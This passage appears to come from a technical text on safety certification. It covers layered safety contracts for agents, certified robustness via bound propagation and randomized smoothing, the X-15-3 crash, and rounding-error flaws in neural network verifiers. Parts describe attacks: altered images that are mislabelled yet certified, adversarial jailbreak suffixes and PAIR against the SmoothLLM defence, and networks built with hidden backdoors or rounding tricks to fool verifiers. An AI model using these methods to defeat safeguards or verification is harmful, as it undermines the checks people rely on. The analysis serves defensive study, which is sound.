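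Bensalem and colleagues' own proposal splits safety into three contracts. Their example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms. Before it moves, the first layer checks its plan against the instructions and the home's rules. The second uses sensor data to check that conditions are ones the robot is certified for, and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits speed and force as the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption that the next one needs, so

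P(safe) = P(plan acceptable) × P(conditions acceptable, given that plan) × P(motion safe, given both)

This formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three events, so the layers need not be independent. To apply it to a particular agent, someone must supply the three probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues use 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 as illustrations, loosely based on published results for other systems, and obtain 0.857. At that rate the robot would fail on about one task in seven, and if tasks were independent it would complete ten in a row safely only about 21 per cent of the time.

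The example's illustrative inputs are inconsistent, because a second exact formula, which uses the rates at which layers fail together, gives 0.826 for the same probability. A third formula, presented as a lower bound, gives 0.830, which is above 0.826. It is actually an upper bound, because it doesn't subtract the chance that all three layers fail together. The simplest lower bound, 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77, is correct and requires only each layer's overall success rate.

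The paper also proves that a design needs at least three separate stages. The proof starts from three requirements, which amount to one check before the agent observes the world, one after it observes but before it acts, and one during the action. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these requirements, so anyone who doubts it would have to dispute them.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. They treat the language model as a fixed black box, so they would have to estimate the probabilities again after every update. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, which rules out the standard statistical methods for estimating those probabilities. If several layers use the same language model, a single fault can defeat them all. Until researchers solve these problems, the paper calls its formulas a "principled certification target rather than deployable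 certificates". That description is accurate, so a product that cited the paper as proof of safety would be overstating its results.

### Sample space, constants and horizon

A reader can test whether a claim names its sample space by completing the sentence "in 99 per cent of ...". If the claim says only "99 per cent safe", it may omit an important restriction. Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which language models failed to notice 12 per cent of requests outside their permitted task. When the testers disguised the requests, the figure rose to 71 per cent. Both figures are correct for the requests tested, but an attacker chooses the disguised ones.

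Each constant in the theorem also needs a source, which may be a proof, a measurement or a guess. If a constant is a guess, the final probability is a guess too. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) observes that most algorithms in its field still fix the multiplier at a single value. Measurement can take many trials. For example, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 actions, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, on the same version of the system and under the conditions of use.

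The horizon is the period that the probability covers. SafeOpt's theorem covers the whole run. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) titles its safety theorem "per-iteration safety", and a reader should check what such a result implies for a whole run. If each of 30 trials has a 99 per cent guarantee, the guarantee for all 30 together may be as low as 70 per cent.

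Agents act far more often than that. Suppose each action has one chance in 10,000 of causing a failure, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in 10,000 actions is

1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. After 1,000 actions it is about 10 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent.

If failures aren't independent, the same failure rate per action is compatible with almost any chance of failure over a whole deployment. If one deployment in 10,000 has a fault that makes every action fail, and the rest have none, 9,999 users out of 10,000 never see a failure. If instead every deployment fails exactly once in 10,000 actions, at an unpredictable moment, every user sees one. If a designer wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any failure in 10,000 actions, and knows nothing about how failures are related, the rate per action must be no more than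 one in a million. Testing would take about three million trials without a failure to confirm that rate.

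## Certified robustness: what a certificate covers

The failure rates in the previous section apply to inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker instead searches for an input that makes the system fail, and with many image classifiers the search is easy. A change too slight for a person to notice can change the label, and an input altered this way is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate proves that there are no adversarial examples within a given distance, called the certified radius, of one particular input.

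To state a radius, someone has to decide how to measure a change. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, scaled here to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), so that one grey level is 1/255. Two measures are common:

- The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number.
- The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary distance.

If 10,000 numbers in an image each change by 0.01, the total change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 1. A norm ball is the set of all images that differ from the original by no more than a given size.

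### Bounds propagated through the network

One kind of certificate is computed by tracking the whole ball of inputs through the network, layer by layer. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), underlies all recent leading methods for training certifiable networks. It defines the ball with the ℓ∞ norm and has four steps.

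1. Give every input number an interval with a centre μ and a radius r. At the start, r is the size of change to be certified.
2. At a layer that computes Wz + b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights with all minus signs removed.
3. At a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, apply the same rule to both ends of the interval.
4. At the output, calculate a lower bound on the top class's score minus each other class's score. If every bound is positive, no input in the ball can change the answer.

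A network with two inputs shows the method at work. Let

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ - x₂)

and let the top class lead the other by a + b - 1. At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the lead is 1. If each input may change by 0.2, then a and b each lie between 0.6 and 1.4, so the lead is at least 0.2 and the method issues a certificate.

If each input may change by 0.3, a and b can each fall to 0.4. The lower bound on the lead is then -0.2, so the method can't certify the answer. The answer is still safe, because a + b equals 2x₁ over this range and the true lead never falls below 0.4. The bound is too low because the method calculates it as if a and b could reach their lowest values together, although a change in x₂ that lowers one raises the other. The method therefore certifies changes only up to 0.25, while the true limit is 0.5.

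The method is therefore sound but incomplete. If the computer's arithmetic is reliable, it never certifies an unsafe answer, but it fails to certify some safe ones. A complete verifier would settle every case. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that settling every case is NP-complete for ordinary rectifier networks, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

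A cheaper method keeps a single number for each layer, its Lipschitz constant. This is the same idea as the slope limit in SafeOpt: the constant limits how much the layer can magnify a change. Multiplying the constants gives a limit L for the whole network. If the top class leads the runner-up by M, the certified ℓ2 radius is

M/(√2 · L)

With L = 1 and scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the radius is 0.21. The calculation takes one run of the network. In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build networks from layers whose constants are at most 1.

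### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier from the network instead of analysing the network itself. This smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. To make each copy, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen and colleagues were the first to prove the best possible one.

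To certify an image, the program does the following.

1. It runs the network on 100 noisy copies and picks the label with the most votes.
2. It runs the network on 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that label.
3. From the count it calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the label's true share of the vote. The chance that p is too high is at most α, which is usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, it reports the label and the ℓ2 radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

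Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive the same label. Then p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, and the certified radius is

0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced this vote. Such a network gives the wrong label to 1 per cent of the noisy copies, and in the worst case those copies all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the attacker's change. The boundary is 2.326 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the image a distance s towards it, the correct label's share falls to

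Φ(2.326 - s/0.5)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a fraction. The share is still about 91 per cent at s = 0.5 and reaches one half at s = 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that no network with the same vote can do worse, and that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone.

Whether 1.16 is large depends on the change. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing every one of them by one grey level has size

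√150,528 / 255 = 1.52

which is outside the radius, although hardly anyone would see the difference. A sticker covering 10 × 10 pixels, and changing each of their 300 numbers by half the full range, has size 8.7. The certificate does cover any change at all to a single number, or a change of one grey level to about 88,000 of them. It leaves open whether the larger changes would alter the label.

### What the vote certifies

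The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still change its answer after a tiny alteration to the input. If an engineer certifies the smoothed classifier but runs the original network once on each camera image to save time, the system in use has no certificate.

In return, the theorem assumes nothing about the network. In the assumption ledger for the Rohrs loop, most rows concerned facts about the plant that nobody could guarantee. Here the program generates the noise, so the designer controls whether the main mathematical assumption, that the noise is Gaussian, holds. Researchers can also put other programs in front of the network. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. This model estimates some of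 the noise incorrectly and produces slightly odd images, so the researchers train the classifier to handle the worst of these errors. The certificate remains valid despite the errors, though they can shrink its radius.

α limits only the chance that an unlucky draw of random copies makes a certificate wrong. With α at one in 1,000, about ten of 10,000 certified images may have a radius that is too large. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. The second claim doesn't hold for the worked certificate, where reducing α to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies shrinks the radius only from 1.16 to 1.15. Their first objection stands, since no number of copies brings the failure probability to zero.

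Abstention is a more practical weakness. In everyday use, a program can take fewer votes to save time and abstain when the result is too close. In one ImageNet test, with α at 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 votes, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. They point out that an attacker can force abstentions within the certified radius by moving the image to where the vote is nearly tied. A car that must brake for a pedestrian needs an answer, but the certificate guarantees only that the classifier won't give a different answer, so it may still abstain. In the worked example, an engineer could rely on the classifier to answer for changes up to 0.5, since the label would keep at least 91 per cent of the vote.

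### Stable answers can be wrong

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that if the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. Calculating it requires correct labels, which test images have but the images a deployed system receives do not.

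Even certified accuracy assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere in the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They examined a classifier with a proven accuracy of 87 per cent under any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel. They moved each of 100 test digits, within that limit, towards a training image of a different digit. They also altered 50 digits by hand, and asked 40 people to label samples of the results.

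The classifier gave the original label to 96 per cent of the automatically altered images, but agreed with the people on only 63 per cent. It agreed with them on 12 per cent of the images altered by hand. People now saw a different digit in many of these images, but the classifier usually kept the original label, as its developers had proved it would. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The mistake was to assume that a change of 0.4 never alters which digit a person sees.

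A limit of 0.4 is very large for black-and-white digits, since it allows a white stroke to darken to 0.6 and the black background to brighten to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which researchers had achieved robustness to such large changes. For photographs, the changes that present certificates cover are too small. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 size 19, far beyond the radii of around 1 that researchers certify on such images.

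Increasing the radius would not solve the problem. Random speckle of size 19, spread over the same photograph, is invisible, but a ball large enough to include it also includes the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a measure could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

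Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for altered images that a classifier would both mislabel and certify. Their attack makes changes larger than the certified radius, but keeps them smooth and nearly colourless so the picture still looks natural. The table covers classifiers based on randomized smoothing, and compares the average certified radius of ordinary images with that of the altered, mislabelled ones.

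| Images | Noise σ | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this holds only at the lowest noise level. The attack may have been weaker there because they tried only ten of the possible wrong labels to save computing time. They also attacked classifiers certified by bound propagation, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 grey levels for each number. These classifiers correctly labelled and certified 28 to 29 per cent of ordinary images on average, and mislabelled and certified about 33 per cent of the altered ones.

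All those certificates are true. A certificate with radius 0.65 on an altered image proves that every image within 0.65 of it gets the same label. If the original photograph has a different label, it must lie further away, and the attack was designed to ensure that it does. A large radius is therefore not evidence that nobody has tampered with an image. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point and shows that attackers can even use certificates to guide their search. The median successful change its attack finds is more than 10 per cent smaller than with similar attacks.

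### Accuracy, computing time and other measures of size

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy on unaltered images was 67 per cent with the noise level σ at 0.25, 57 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 1.0. The corresponding certified accuracies were 49 per cent at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at radius 1 and 12 per cent at radius 3. Networks built for Lipschitz certificates also lose accuracy on unaltered images when trained for a larger radius. When Hu and colleagues trained their largest network for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57 to 41 per cent.

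Smoothing is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time, compared with 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 votes. They certified only 500 images, because 50,000 would have taken about two months. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses 500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. A certified accuracy of 37 per cent measured on 500 images has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Using fewer copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.2σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000.

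The largest gap in smoothing's coverage is for ℓ∞ size, a measure by which a change of a few grey levels to every pixel is small. A change's ℓ2 size can be up to √d times its ℓ∞ size, where d is the number of values in the image. The simple way to get an ℓ∞ certificate is therefore to divide the ℓ2 radius by √d. For the worked certificate, this gives 1.16/388, or about three-quarters of a grey level.

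Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that no other noise distribution does much better. Any noise that certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible network must have a variance that grows in proportion to d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each input value. Certifying a change of 8 grey levels with the same 99 per cent vote would require a σ of about 5.2, more than five times the full brightness range.

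Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the information in images as they get larger, but their theorem alone doesn't show this. Cohen and colleagues observe that a higher-resolution image can tolerate stronger noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels some of it. An image with four times as many pixels on each side needs four times as much noise for the same ℓ∞ radius, but averaging 4 × 4 blocks also reduces the noise fourfold. So higher resolution by itself need not make the problem worse. For ImageNet the practical conclusion still holds, since accuracy had already fallen to 44 per cent at σ = 1.

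The theorem applies only to certificates that work for every network, so it does not limit bound propagation, which uses a particular network's weights. Smoothing also remains useful for small ℓ∞ changes to small images. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, changing every pixel value by 2 grey levels produces an ℓ2 change of only 0.43.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table below shows results from Hu and colleagues, whose networks use Lipschitz certificates and have up to two billion parameters. Radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm, and accuracies are percentages. The CIFAR results used extra training images made by a generative model. The last row gives Cohen and colleagues' 2019 smoothing result for comparison.

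| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.14 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57 | 37 |

Hu and colleagues improved on earlier Lipschitz networks, the best of which had certified 14.2 per cent of ImageNet at radius 1. But smoothing did better at that radius seven years earlier, with a far smaller network. The Lipschitz certificate, however, has no failure probability and needs only one run of the network.

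The smaller radius, 36/255, covers less than it seems to. It allows at most 1,296 numbers to change by one grey level each, which is 42 per cent of the numbers in a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1 per cent of those in a 224 × 224 photograph. Hedayatnia and colleagues report that their denoising method set new records for smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier method it lists. The ℓ1 size of a perturbation is the sum of its absolute changes. The method calculates votes rather than counting them, using an approximate probability distribution and a simplified network that is treated as linear around each image. The smoothing theorem needs a true lower bound on the vote, and an approximation provides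 one only if its error is also bounded. Without that error bound, the 81 per cent would apply only to the simplified network, and comparing it with sampled certificates would be misleading.

### Language models

Neither kind of certificate applies easily to language models. Brau and colleagues explain that attention, the operation that relates words to one another in these models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed replacements that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network that uses attention, certified at radii comparable to those of image networks. Gaussian noise also suits text poorly. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that words come from a fixed vocabulary, so adding a small random number to one has no clear meaning.

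The best-known attempt, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters instead. It is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. If each altered copy independently has a probability β of failing as a jailbreak, the probability that the defence succeeds is

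**the probability that at least half of N copies fail, when each fails with probability β**

Suppose changing the characters breaks the attack in each copy independently with probability β. With ten copies and β = 0.8, the probability that the attack fails in at least half of them is 99.4 per cent. With β = 0.4 it is 37 per cent, so voting helps only if changing the characters usually breaks the attack.

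The certificate's value for β depends on an assumption about attacks that add an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that makes the attack work, to an ordinary request. The assumption is that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. β can then be calculated from the chance that the defence's random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. For example, if the suffix makes up half of a 200-character prompt, k is 5, and the defence changes 20 characters at random, at least five of the changes land in the suffix more than 99 per cent of the time.

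*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In its tests on two kinds of attack, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, and didn't drop to zero at any particular k. One of them, PAIR, relies on the meaning of the prompt, which can survive a few misspellings. The paper instead assumes that an attack still succeeds with some small probability after k changes, and estimates that probability from observed attacks. This second assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on future attacks resembling past ones.

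The image certificates make no such assumption and cover every change within the radius, however the attacker finds it, whereas SmoothLLM's certificate covers only fragile suffixes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses this family of defences theoretically and says that its method can protect any language model, including one whose weights are secret. A reader should ask what any such guarantee assumes about the attacker's prompt. The reader should also ask who or what decides whether a response is harmful, because the vote can be no more reliable than that judgement.

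### The case for certificates

Researchers develop certificates in response to a long run of failed defences. Someone would propose a defence and show that it stopped the known attacks, and then others would break it with a better attack. Cohen and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse game". A certificate ends the game within its stated set of changes because the proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which testing against known attacks cannot do.

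Tramèr and colleagues changed what the image showed, and Ghiasi and colleagues made changes larger than the certified radius. Neither group found a change inside a certified ball that altered the certified answer. Their criticism applies to the choice of perturbation set, and to people who treat a certificate as proof that a label is correct or an image is genuine.

A norm ball is the right set for some errors, such as rounding. A camera that rounds each value to the nearest grey level introduces an error of at most half a level, so the total error in a 224 × 224 image has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.76. This is less than the radius of 1.16 in the worked example, so the certificate covers every possible rounding error.

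## Check the system that runs, not only the model that was proved

A certified radius can cover a camera's rounding errors, but the computer that runs the classifier also rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication. Many proofs treat that arithmetic as exact, just as the theorems about adaptive controllers assumed that motors could carry out any command. The hardware, the arithmetic or the program that checked the proof may behave differently from what the proof assumes.

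### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Two of the three aircraft had conventional controllers with fixed gains. The other, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, on its 65th flight, the X-15-3 broke up during its descent and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

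An aircraft's tail has less effect in thin air, so the best gain changes greatly between the ground and the edge of space. Thompson and Welsh explain how the MH-96 adaptive controller searched for that gain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*.

1. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which the loop driving the tail would first become unstable.
2. A circuit measured the size of these oscillations and compared it with a fixed level.
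3. If the oscillations were below that level, a motor raised the gain. If they were above it, the motor lowered the gain.

The controller was therefore designed to run at the edge of instability, with a gain margin close to zero. It had no stability proof, so the accident didn't refute a theorem. But the design assumed that the tail would follow the controller's commands, and theorems about adaptive control often assume this too.

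The gain could be too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contained some of the frequency that the filter picked out, so they lowered the gain unnecessarily. This was usually harmless, because the aircraft handled acceptably in the atmosphere even at minimum gain. Large, slow signals were more dangerous because they saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose until the loop became unstable.

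The oscillation then grew until the tail reached its rate limit of 26 degrees per second. A rate limit adds delay. If the controller commands a sine wave twice as large as the tail can follow, the tail moves in a sawtooth that lags the command by 60 degrees. That lag would use up all the phase margin that optimal state feedback guarantees. Describing function analysis, an old pencil-and-paper method, uses such calculations to predict when an oscillation will sustain itself. NASA (2015) quotes Jeb Orr, an engineer who took part in a later review of the accident, as saying that designers relying only on simulation might have missed this case.

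Engineers already knew about the rate limit. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it caused trouble when they connected the controller to a full-size mock-up of the control system. Slack in the mechanical linkage also absorbed small movements, which made the gain drift too high. The engineers reduced both problems before the first flight, but the aircraft still became briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights, because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and the pitch commands had used up all the surfaces' available movement.

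### The last flight

The table gives the main events, using times from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Minutes and seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | An experiment's motor begins to arc, sending electrical noise through the aircraft |
| 1:33 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes too far and starts a slow drift in heading |
| 2:58 | Adams takes manual control of the steering rockets |
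| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The tail begins to oscillate at its rate limit |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Above the atmosphere, small rockets steered the aircraft. To save fuel, the MH-96 switched them on when its average gain rose to 90 per cent and off when it fell to 60 per cent. The electrical noise kept the gain down, so the automatic rockets were off for almost the whole time the aircraft needed them, and no light or dial showed the pilot that they were off.

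Adams then used the manual rocket controls, but apparently misread his main attitude indicator, which had two modes and did not show which was in use. He turned the aircraft further off course until it was flying sideways, and it entered a spin. Ground controllers had seen signs of trouble, but 36 seconds before he reported the spin, they told him he was in "real good shape".

During the spin, large signals kept the gain circuit from detecting the oscillation, and the gain rose to its maximum. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, the gain should have dropped, but it stayed high and the pitch loop became unstable. The tail swung back and forth through 20 degrees as fast as it could move, so neither Adams nor the controller could use it to steady the aircraft.

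Barshi and colleagues conclude that the accident happened because the experiment's equipment was not tested for high altitude, and because neither the aircraft's design nor ground control gave the pilot adequate warning. The motor was a commercial part that had caused no trouble on lower flights. They conclude that Adams would very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission. They also think he could probably have prevented the final oscillation by switching off the MH-96, as the procedure for manual control required, although his workload was extremely high. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo.

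Barshi and colleagues nevertheless attribute the structural break-up to the oscillation that the adaptive controller caused. Thompson and Welsh likewise concluded that the adaptive feature was not solely to blame but "cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have worked despite such practical limits. In slides on adaptive control, Hovakimyan blames the crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". That explanation omits most of the causes, and "stable" is misleading because nobody had proved the controller stable and it became unstable in flight.

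### What a re-simulation can show

In their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived and spun, and the adaptive gain oscillated.

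Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that had a stability proof and applied the same fault. This time the aircraft completed its flight. They concluded that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident".

That conclusion goes far beyond the experiment, which covered one planned path, with and without one fault. The fault also differs from the one in NASA's accounts, where noise lowered the gain and switched off the steering rockets. The paper lists the engine, the tail surfaces and the rudder as controls, but no steering rockets. In the simulation the tail surface stayed weak to the end, whereas the real disturbance stopped before the spin was reported.

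The actuator model is also a problem, because it limits how far the tail can turn but the paper gives no limit on how fast. With the published natural frequency of 90 hertz, the modelled tail would respond to a 10-degree step at up to about 2,600 degrees per second, a hundred times the real limit. The stability proof accounts for the angle limit, but it uses linear approximations around the planned path, and an aircraft coming out of a hypersonic spin is far from that path.

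Dydek and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, after which the fatal oscillation began. They worked from the radio transcript, saying that recorded flight data were not available, although Thompson and Welsh had published recordings of the pitch gain and a tail actuator's position. They attribute their new controller's success partly to its conventional part, but they report no test of that part alone.

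A re-simulation can show that a fault is enough to bring down a simulated aircraft, and that another controller survives the same fault. To show what brought down the real aircraft, investigators have to compare the simulation with flight records. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data alongside simulation in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*.

NASA tested an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket by flying the prototype software on an F/A-18 jet. Engineers made the jet's pitch response match the rocket's and flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. The flights tested the software itself on a real computer, although the jet's actuators were not the rocket's.

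### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Neural networks have no tail surfaces, but they do run on hardware with limits. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven. Near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8. Consider the sum

100,000,000 + 1 - 100,000,000

The exact answer is 1. A single-precision computer that works from left to right gets 0, because rounding removes the 1 in the first addition. If it combines the two large numbers first, it gets 1.

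Researchers first showed in 2021 and 2022 that floating-point errors could defeat certificates. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) found inputs that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had declared the answer safe. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) built a network with a hidden backdoor that a verifier missed. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) found adversarial examples inside certified radii, even for simple linear classifiers.

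One response is to make the verifier allow for its own rounding. Interval arithmetic can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the exact result always lies between them. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a deployed network doesn't produce the exact result. They distinguish two properties:

- A verifier has theoretical soundness if its limits contain the output that exact arithmetic would give.
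- It has practical soundness if its limits contain the output that the deployed computer actually gives.

They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants. In the sum above, a verifier that combines the two large numbers first gets lower and upper bounds of 1, which are correct in exact arithmetic, but the deployed computer works from left to right and gets 0.

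Someone who wanted to deceive the verifier could put this sum inside a network and make the classifier's answer depend on it. The verifier would examine only how the network behaves when the sum is 1, while users would get the behaviour produced when it is 0. Szász and colleagues built adversarial networks that respond to features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of the calculations, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

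They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a graphics card may use a different one on each run. A verifier doesn't have to try them all, because a standard formula limits the rounding error for every order:

error ≤ (n - 1) × u × (sum of the sizes of the n numbers)

Here u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for single precision. For 1,000 numbers no larger than 0.1, the error is at most about 0.006. For the three numbers above, it can be as large as 24, so a verifier using the formula could not rule out an answer of 0. A network computes many such sums in sequence. The error allowances accumulate from layer to layer, so the verifier can certify less.

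How serious the problem is depends on who made the network. Szász and colleagues designed theirs to defeat verifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how often certificates fail for ordinary networks. If rounding changes a network's scores only slightly, it can change the answer only where the top two classes are almost tied. A developer can guard against this by requiring the top score to lead by more than the worst rounding error. A buyer who gets both the network and its certificate from an unknown supplier has more reason to worry.

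### Checking the verifier

A verifier can also contain ordinary programming mistakes, which are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer in difficult cases. Competitions between verifiers expose some of these mistakes, when one program reports that a property is proved and another finds a counterexample. If no program finds the counterexample, the mistake remains hidden.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, trained networks to contain known counterexamples that were hard for standard attacks to find. Any verifier that declared such a network safe had to be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

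Another approach is to make the verifier write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this to an existing verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The small network from the previous section shows how such a proof can work. It had

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ - x₂)

and the top class led by a + b - 1. When each input could vary by 0.3 around x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, interval bound propagation failed to certify the answer. A proof needs only three facts:

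a ≥ x₁ + x₂

b ≥ x₁ - x₂

x₁ ≥ 0.7

Adding the first two facts to twice the third gives a + b ≥ 1.4, so the lead is at least 0.4. The verifier has to find the multipliers 1, 1 and 2, which can take a long search in a large network. The checker only has to confirm the three facts and do the addition, which it can do with exact fractions.

For larger networks, the verifier usually has to split the problem into cases, depending on which rectifiers are active. The proof then contains a calculation like this for each case, and the checker must also confirm that no case is missing. A checker can be short enough for people to inspect closely, or even to prove correct. Proof assistants, the programs mathematicians use to check proofs, often rely on a small checker for the same reason.

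Checking a proof this way protects against bugs in the verifier's search. It doesn't solve the problem that Szász and colleagues raise, because the checked statement is still about exact numbers unless the proof models the deployed arithmetic.

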